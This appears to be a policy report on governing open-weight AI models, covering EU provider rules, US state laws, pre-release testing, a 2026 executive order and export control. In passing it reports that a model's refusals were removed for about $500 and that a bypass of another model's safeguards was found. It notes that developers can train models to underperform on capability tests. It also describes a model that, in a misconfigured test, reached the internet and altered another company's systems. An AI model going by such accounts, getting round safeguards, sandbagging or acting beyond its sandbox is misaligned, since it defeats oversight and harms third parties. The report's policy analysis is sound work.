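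The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the provider to recall a model. For open weights, a recall could end only official distribution. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 of the recipients had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

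### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The threshold is roughly whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Qwen2.5-32B was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so a developer would have to fine-tune it on about 6 trillion to reach that threshold. The worked example uses 8 billion, about 1/750 of that amount.

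If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the limit is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. A modifier that exceeds the applicable limit with a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new version, but its documentation only has to cover the changes.

The test misses the cheap alterations that matter most for safety. Yong and colleagues removed Kimi K2.5's refusals for about $500. At $2 an hour, $500 would pay for 250 hours on an H100, or about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the speed assumed above. A third of 10²⁵ FLOP is roughly 9,000 times as much. The test also misses large improvements made through distillation, such as DeepSeek's. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that a developer who makes such changes is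 a provider, but the developer would have little warning.

The Commission set the limit high so that most people can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties, and it expects few of them to exceed it for now. It justifies the limit partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the risks of such large changes. This implies that the original provider should foresee the risks of smaller changes, including the removal of refusals, which would be a good reason to expect open-weight models to be tested with their refusals removed.

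### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the total. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computation itself, so a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is not covered. The law has no clause on distillation. Some duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

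New York's legislature originally tried to cover distilled models. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill it first passed covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* says distillation meant using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

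The final RAISE Act omits the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also drops the $100 million test for models and uses California's $500 million revenue test for large developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Accredited universities doing academic research are exempt.

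The dropped clause would not have covered the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, because R1 took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train and so was not a frontier model. Even if the teacher had been large enough to qualify, the cost floor could still have excluded the student. At $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning in the worked example costs about $2,200. Adding the base model's pre-training brings the total to about $4.9 million, still just under the floor. The bill also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. It was better suited to covering a large laboratory that made a smaller version of its own flagship than a newcomer that copied one cheaply.

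Even the largest open models may fall outside both states' laws. If Kimi K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pre-training took about a fifth of the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, unless reinforcement learning supplied much of the remaining compute.

Illinois's SB 315 may not count training computation the same way California's law does. Under SB 315, a distilled model's status would depend on whether the teacher model's computation counts toward the threshold, and a modified model's status would depend on whether the original model's training counts.

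### Alternatives to counting computation

Lawmakers could regulate models based on tests of what they can do, so that a distilled model would face the same rules as any other model with the same abilities. Özcan and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which the openness of a release depends on a risk assessment. Capability tests would miss a dangerous model if the testers failed to draw out its abilities or if its developer trained it to do badly on them. They would wrongly flag a model that had memorised the answers, and perhaps a biology research model that did well on harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Testing is also expensive for small developers and comes only after they have paid for training. A published test would at least let them plan ahead, which is harder with a classified threshold like the American one.

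Another option is to add the teacher's training compute to the student's. The table applies this to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, using R1 and a hypothetical teacher that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

| Student | Teacher | Student alone | Student plus teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5 billion weights | R1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 32.5 billion weights | Imaginary teacher | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
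| 1.5 billion weights | Imaginary teacher | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |

Counting a teacher's training computation toward its student's total seems worse than the present rule, because it would mostly bring weak models over the threshold. R1's student would still fall below it, while the hypothetical teacher's small student would exceed it even if it had learned very little. R1's smallest student retained only 26% of its teacher's programming score. The rule would also be hard to apply, because the owners of closed models rarely disclose their training computation, and many models learn from web pages that contain other models' answers. If each student became the teacher of the next, the total would keep growing even as ability declined.

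A developer's size is easier to check, and distillation cannot disguise it. Large companies can also better afford to comply. But the same weights are equally dangerous whether a start-up or a multinational publishes them. A revenue test alone would miss a well-funded laboratory with few customers and cover a bank that fine-tunes a harmless chatbot. California and New York avoid the second error by applying their revenue test only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold, so the test cannot bring in a distilled model below that threshold.

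Designating models case by case suits distilled models best, because officials can consider test results, users and tools together. They could still designate a harmless model because it is popular, or overlook a dangerous but little-known one. Providers also face some uncertainty, since they must wait six months after a designation before asking the Commission to reconsider.

Timing is a bigger problem for open weights. A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic-risk duties from that moment, which can come before release. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, the duties begin only when it informs the provider. By then, people may have been downloading the weights for months. To act in time, the Commission would need test results before publication, but open-source developers below the threshold have no routine duty to provide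 them.

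## Testing before release and release in stages

Developers can't take back a model once people have copies of it, even if later tests show it is dangerous. Researchers, companies and governments have therefore looked for ways to test open-weight models before publication and hold back any that prove too dangerous. In 2026 the United States set up a voluntary review of powerful new models, but reportedly exempted those with open weights. Developers can also release a model in stages, which gives testers and defenders some time with it before the weights are public.

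### How testing weights differs from testing a service

A company that hosts a model can test the whole service, including the model's refusals, the filters around it and the checks on new customers. Before it publishes weights, it has to disregard these safeguards and find out what other people could turn the model into.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later withdraw them. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 1 unit a month for three years, but might also cause harm worth 10 units a month. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after two months of harm, the net loss is 18 units, compared with a net gain of 36 if the model causes no harm. Hosting the model is therefore beneficial on average if the chance of harm is below two in three. If the developer publishes the weights, the harm can continue for all three years, and publication is beneficial on average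 only if the chance of harm is below one in ten.

These numbers are invented, and real harm might fall as defences improve. But the example shows why uncertainty that is acceptable for a hosted model may be far too great for open weights. Tse and colleagues likewise conclude that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

### From threat model to decision

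A workable review starts with a threat model, which is a written account of who might misuse the model, what they already have and what harm they could do. The developer should plan for the most capable group likely to try, because that group can share its altered version of the model with everyone else.

The threat model also determines which dangers the developer tests for, and existing proposals differ on which to include. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Anthropic wants both open and closed models tested for it. Testing for it seems wiser, since a developer that discovers the problem after publishing the weights cannot correct the copies people have already downloaded.

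Testers then try to make the model as dangerous as the people in the threat model could, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They can begin with little effort by removing its refusals, connecting it to search and other tools, and running existing tests. If the model falls far short of the danger level, they can stop there. If it comes close, they need to train it further in the field of concern.

The test result needs a margin for chance as well as for better attack methods. If an altered model solves 20 of 100 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 29%. A developer that had set its limit at 30% would then have almost no margin left to cover an attacker with better data.

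The next step is to estimate marginal risk by comparing the altered model with what is already available, including open models altered in the same way. A fixed baseline keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. For example, if no model may score more than 20 points above the best open model of a given date, the seventh in a series of three-point improvements on that model exceeds the limit, even though it is only three points better than the sixth.

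The developer should choose the limits before seeing the results, because by then it will have spent heavily on the model and will want to publish it. The table shows one way to turn the results into a decision.

| Ability after hostile alteration | Equally capable open models | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the danger level | Any | Publish |
| Close to the danger level | Several | Publish if the model is within the fixed baseline's limit |
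| Close to the danger level | None | Host the model, give defenders access and test again |
| Above the danger level | Any | Keep the weights private |

The last row would sometimes block the release of a model that adds little to what the public already has. But without it, one careless release would justify releasing every later model of the same ability.

Finally, the developer records what it tested, how it altered the model, how much it spent, what it compared the model with and who made the release decision. A public version can leave out hazardous details while still letting other developers learn from the test and outsiders check whether the decision followed from the results. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the tools or the release method. A company that has tested a model only as a hosted service would therefore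 have to assess it again before publishing the weights.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models".

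The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for publishing a model, and it does not mention open weights.

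The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count. The 30 days also end when trusted partners get access, not when the public does. For a hosted model, wider access after that is a matter of degree, and the company can reverse it. Publishing the weights cannot be undone, but the order provides no separate review before that step.

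An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to a critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases. Thirty days may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to also train and test a hostile version of the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps in the order, including too short a review, narrow criteria and developers that decline to take part.

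### The August framework and the open-weight exemption

The administration finished the framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended and that the White House had no plans to publish the document.

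People familiar with the meeting said officials had told the companies that the framework would not apply to their Chinese rivals' open-weight models (The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). American open-weight models are reportedly exempt too (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). But Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials at the same meeting said they were considering whether to include open models later.

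The public may not learn of any such change. As of 13 October, outsiders still did not know which models were covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The administration has since concentrated on a separate voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some signatories publish weights, but the reported milestones concern how companies monitor their models, not whether they should publish the weights. No Chinese developer attended the meeting.

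Officials have said little in public about why they exempted open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that the framework had to be flexible. He added that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours, The Straits Times reported. That objection to regulation does not explain the exemption, because a flexible voluntary scheme could cover open models as easily as closed ones.

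A more practical argument for the exemption is that Chinese developers might refuse to take part. The review would then delay only American open models and leave more of the market to Chinese ones. However, American and British government testers did examine Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released the weights, so reviewing a Chinese model in advance is at least possible, although Moonshot did not need their approval to release it.

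In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the exclusion "short-sighted and counterproductive". He attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. He thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban, but that this was no reason to exempt the models from testing.

His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, it reached the internet because the test was misconfigured, and it altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exemption, deciding to publish them would remove the newer model from government review, even though Meta would have less control over it than over the older one.

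Reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves and test the model without them. The objection that testing is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards therefore applies only to reviews that test the model as released. MacCarthy instead answers the objection by saying that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. This reply is weaker, because a closed provider can still cut off a user who does so.

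### Three other proposals

Anthropic set out its position in July, after reports that some officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The company said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the proposed ban would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted testing before release to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

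In *Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan and colleagues propose several levels of openness. AI safety institutes would develop thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as biology. Developers would release most models openly, but would offer those above the thresholds only to approved researchers, and only if the scientific benefit were clear. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026 sorts models into green, yellow and red zones and recommends full release only for those in the green zone.

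| Proposal | Who decides | Test | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | The NSA says which models are covered, and the developer decides on release | Classified hacking benchmark | The order sets no penalty |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Hacking, biology and alignment | Not specified |
| Özcan and colleagues | The developer, using the institutes' thresholds | Risk assessment with evidence that release is safe | Access for approved researchers, or no release |
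| Tse and colleagues | The developer | Ability after tampering, compared with existing models | Restricted or staged release, or suspension in the red zone |

Anthropic's proposal would apply the same rule to open and closed models, but failing the tests could affect them very differently. The owner of a closed model can add filters or restrict its customers and try again, while the developer of an open model may have no lasting safeguard to add and might never be able to publish. For the most capable models, the rule could therefore amount to the ban on open weights that Anthropic says it does not want. That might be justified if the tests found a grave danger. The most important parts of the proposal are then the standard for passing and the choice of who applies it, and Anthropic specified neither.

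Amodei also wants tests to settle whether open weights help attackers more than defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. Tests can measure how much help the model gives, but not how quickly hospitals, vaccine makers or software companies would respond, so reviewers need to assess defences separately. Tse and colleagues include such an assessment as "societal resilience", and accept that the same model could be too dangerous to publish in one year and acceptable in another.

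Özcan and colleagues would make the developer argue that release is safe, using the UK AI Security Institute's "safety case" method, in which a developer makes precise claims and supports each with evidence. The method suits an irreversible decision because missing evidence counts against release. As an example, they compare two models from 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests. The comparison shows how differently developers behave, but general scores do not prove that R1 was equally useful for weapons.

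The November framework describes testing in the most detail, but it leaves developers, including its co-author Z.AI, to judge the results. It also allows lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. As under the EU's capability standard, a dangerous model could therefore receive less scrutiny once closed models had moved further ahead. The framework's red lines do not move with the frontier and could still stop such a model, but only if the lighter checks detected the danger.

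### Cost, capture and secrecy

A full worst-case test could cost more than a small developer can afford. Exempting less capable models, as Anthropic and Tse and colleagues suggest, would spare most small developers this test, because a cheap first test would show that their models are weak. A small firm that fine-tunes a powerful open model for legal work would not qualify for this exemption, but it could rely on the original developer's test if the testers had tried stronger alterations than the firm's own.

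Governments could also pay for tests, but CAISI, the American testing centre, has little money. The centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If each worst-case test cost $1 million, the low end of what OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend on computing, testing ten models would use up the centre's annual budget.

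A mandatory review would also give companies and politicians a reason to try to control it. Closed developers would gain if strict tests kept free competitors off the market, while Nvidia gains if open models stay available, since people need chips to run them. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for later administrations, and prefers voluntary sharing with the testing centre. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also warns of political abuse, but calls for Congress to pass rules with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The Associated Press reports that the testing centre's staff have been asked to report informally to the White House, which makes it harder to guarantee that testers are independent.

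Secret criteria make favouritism harder to detect. Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the framework is still changing. Mitchell reported that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. If the test questions were public, developers could train models to pass, and some questions might help an attacker. Publishing who decides, how long the review takes and how to appeal would carry neither risk. Developers also need to know roughly which abilities will cause a model to fail, so that they can decide in time whether to filter their training data.

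The criteria also need to keep up with technical change. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any threshold, whether public or classified, should only be a first screen. Officials would then consider dangerous capabilities, later changes to the model and how the developer plans to release it, including whether the weights will be open.

Voluntary review works best for companies that depend on the government's goodwill. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, developers that decline to take part may find it harder to win federal contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. The Center for American Progress considers the scheme "voluntary" in name only, because in June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch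 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Such pressure has less effect on a company in Beijing that can publish weights from there, and none on weights that are already public. The administration would need authority under an existing law or a new one from Congress to require a permit, as Just Security points out. In November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. Officials would have to use that power before open weights are published, so they would also need a right to advance notice.

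### Vetted access and smaller models

A developer that does not want to publish the weights immediately can still let some outsiders use the model. Özcan and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Approved researchers can download the weights under rules like those of the UK Biobank, which gives vetted scientists access to health data. Or they can experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without copying the weights.

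Letting researchers download the weights gives them more freedom but is much riskier. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights publicly online. Careful vetting only partly solves this problem, because if 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. A leak is as irreversible as a deliberate release, so developers should offer such downloads only for models they could tolerate becoming public.

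A sandbox can let researchers fine-tune a model and examine its internal signals, which ordinary API customers cannot do, while the developer stays in control and can close an account that someone misuses. This preserves much of the research benefit of open weights, but it gives users little of the independence. A hospital cannot use a sandbox to keep its records on its own machines, and the developer may refuse access to its critics. Having an outside body decide who qualifies could at least address the problem of refused access.

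A developer can also keep its best model closed and publish a smaller companion, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. Users get a model they can run privately and adapt, while the developer keeps control of the best model's most dangerous abilities. But a model distilled from a stronger one can retain most of its ability, as the larger models distilled from R1 did, so the companion needs its own worst-case test. The developer can also leave hazardous subjects out of the companion's training data.

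### What a delay gains

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the model's potential for misuse. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues. The staged release gave defenders time with the model, but the published version could still produce working exploits.

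Open models have recently taken about four to seven months to match closed models' hacking ability. If every leading open developer waited another three months, defenders would have seven to ten months. The American framework's 30 days would add at most one month, and nothing if the developer used that time to finish preparing its release.

A developer that delays a release alone gains only the time until someone else publishes an equally capable model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019 because it feared misuse. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own version of the largest model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Competition is closer now. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 only 18 days after Moonshot published Kimi K3, so much of a three-month delay to K3 might have gained nothing.

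The time is also useful only if defenders spend it finding and fixing flaws. A developer could tie publication to that work instead of to a date, for example by waiting until most users had installed the fixes for the worst flaws. The developer would still need to set a final deadline, or one slow supplier could block the release indefinitely.

Defenders can finish fewer tasks in a few months in biology. If Amodei is right that defending against a new pathogen takes years, a three-month delay would barely reduce the danger from a model that could help someone make one. A developer with such a model would have to keep the weights private until defences had improved, or train a new model without the hazardous knowledge.

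## Export control of weights and the free-speech limits on it

The United States has no general licensing requirement for releasing AI models, and its review of powerful models before release is voluntary, so the government needs another legal power to stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights. In June 2026 officials turned to export control, a body of law written mainly for goods such as machine tools and chips. Export control is poorly suited to open weights because it usually stops applying to information once the owner publishes it. The First Amendment may also limit the government's power to require a licence for publishing weights, although the courts have not settled whether weights are speech.

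### How American export control works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of controlled items, each with a code. It once listed model weights under 4E091, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Exporters check the item's code, the reason for the control and the destination to find out whether they need a licence.

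Other rules depend on who will receive the item and how they will use it. The bureau can also notify a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The bureau has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

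An export can take place entirely within the United States. If a laboratory in San Francisco gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the regulations treat this as an export to India, which lawyers call a "deemed export". American citizens and permanent residents are exempt, but many AI researchers are neither, so a control on a model's weights could shut out some of the people who built it. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison.

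### Why publication ends the control

The regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software that its owner has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on an open website.

If a closed model's weights were a controlled item, the developer might need a licence to send them to one engineer in Toronto. Oddly, the exclusion would remove that control if the developer posted the same file for everyone, including foreign armies. The LessWrong essay *The Open Weight Paradox* objects that the exclusion exempts every open-weight model, including those from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

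The exclusion is easier to defend for ordinary technical information. Once a design is public, a licence requirement burdens people who obey the law and hardly affects anyone else. The exclusion also lets scientists publish their work without asking an official first. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the exclusion broadly reflects First Amendment values of free access to information.

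But the bureau has made exceptions. Software with non-standard encryption remains controlled, even when it is public, until the publisher tells the government where to find the source code. Since 2020, files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun have remained controlled even when they are posted online. The bureau could try to write a similar exception for weights.

### Category 4E091

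The Biden administration created category 4E091 in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The category covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and required a licence to export them to any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* describes an exception that eased exports of these weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed that no existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced models to meet them soon.

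Published weights were exempt, and their existence also exempted some closed models. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) lists two such exemptions. A closed model was exempt if training it took fewer operations than training the most powerful published model. A closed model that a company built on published weights was exempt if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.

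If Meta had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, every closed model below that figure would have left the controlled category. Another company could have added about 3 × 10²⁵ operations of its own training to Meta's model and exported the resulting private model freely. The reasoning was sensible, because guarding a model achieves little if foreign rivals can download a better one.

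However, because the rule judged models by their training operations, distillation could have undermined it as it does other compute thresholds. A laboratory could have distilled its controlled flagship into a smaller model, trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and exported that model without needing a licence under this category. Closed models would also have stayed controlled even if an open model had caught up with them through distillation. Kimi K3 would not have changed which models the category covered, because its estimated pre-training falls well below 10²⁶ operations.

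President Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The bureau formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in its rule on remote access to chips (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026), though many accounts, including those of Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review, give an earlier date. Category 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, when the administration used a letter to control two models. Chris McGuire remarked on ChinaTalk that the government was ignoring one set of controls on models while introducing another.

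### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence, "until further notice", before exporting its Mythos or Fable models to any country or making them available to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell customers' citizenship from their location and had no quick way to check it, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

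Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain Anthropic's models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about.

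On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew both controls in a letter of 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day with additional safeguards. Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions in mid-July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The same article reports that the government published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

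### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, under ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, under the export regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for concern, but says that using the second power against every foreign person in the world is unprecedented.

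The larger dispute is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner sends Fable a prompt and receives an answer, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review points out that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access was not a release. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau also treated remote use of software as outside export control. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to change this, but it has not become law.

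The government could reply that distillation turns access into a slow release of the model. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can do this with much effort, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison weakens the government's case but doesn't fully answer it, because developers have already shown that distillation works on a large scale. However, a Canadian lawyer who sends Fable ten prompts a day obtains nothing comparable, and the June order covered her too. A limit on the volume of answers would fit the government's argument much better than a ban on all foreign users.

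The government could also argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model explained how to make a controlled item, the explanation could need a licence even if the weights were never exported. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, and according to Just Security, leading models can probably already generate controlled technical information, including information about weapons. This reasoning supports controlling particular answers, but the June letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

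Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Future challenges will be difficult because ECRA exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. Cremean (2026) argues that courts will uphold such decisions. Challengers can still bring constitutional claims.

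### Whether a letter could stop a publication

Suppose Meta announced plans to publish a powerful model's weights, and the bureau then sent it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Meta could not use the strongest objection to the June order, because publishing weights does hand over the model. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control.

Meta could instead rely on the exclusion for published technology. The government would answer that the weights were still private when the letter arrived, and that uploading them would send a controlled item to every foreigner who could download it. Meta seems to have the better reading, since an exclusion for published material would mean little if publishing it needed a licence. But the company would risk prosecution if it published on that basis, so it would more likely wait and go to court. A letter could therefore probably delay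 publication by a large American company even if its legal basis were weak.

The bureau would have a stronger legal position if it first amended the exclusion, as it did for gun files. Mayer Brown suggests another step, a temporary category for newly controlled items with public technical criteria. Developers would then know before training whether a model was likely to be covered. But this category alone would not override the exclusion for published weights.

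The bureau also has to send a letter before the weights are released, and developers have no general duty to tell officials about a planned release. It would struggle to stop a developer such as Moonshot, which trains and publishes its models outside the United States. The Diffusion Rule had a provision on foreign-made weights, but the bureau removed it in November along with category 4E091, as Holland & Knight notes.

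Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The way the law operates suggests two possible chokepoints. Before publication, a licence requirement can cover a developer's transfers of weights to foreign hosts, partners and staff. After publication, the government can still control the supply of chips that people need to run the model at scale.

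The bureau might also control private improvements to a public model. If an American security company trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws and kept the new weights private, those weights would not be "published" merely because Z.AI had published the original. The bureau could try to require a licence to export them. Foreign developers could still start from the same public model, so the control would protect only what the company's own data and training had added.

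### The cases on computer code

If the government restricted publication, developers would probably argue that it was violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They would cite cases about earlier attempts to control computer code. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a military item and required a licence to export it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice (1999), an appeals court panel ruled two to one in his favour. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to the courts. The panel limited its ruling to source code and said it was not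 deciding that all software is expressive. The ruling is not binding, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the full court never ruled.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The government told him he could export a printed book chapter containing the code but would need a licence to export an electronic version. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This ruling is binding in four states. But the court also said judges should consider what code does and national security. It sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had changed, without deciding whether the licence requirement was constitutional.

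In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), film studios sued the publisher Eric Corley for posting a DVD-decryption program on his magazine's website, and a judge ordered him to remove it. The appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld the order, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A law of this kind is valid if it serves a substantial public interest and does not restrict much more speech than it needs to. The case helps the government because it shows that officials can restrict code even if it is speech. But the order followed a trial about one program, under a copyright law that Congress had passed, so the case gives little guidance on a licence that every developer must obtain before publishing.

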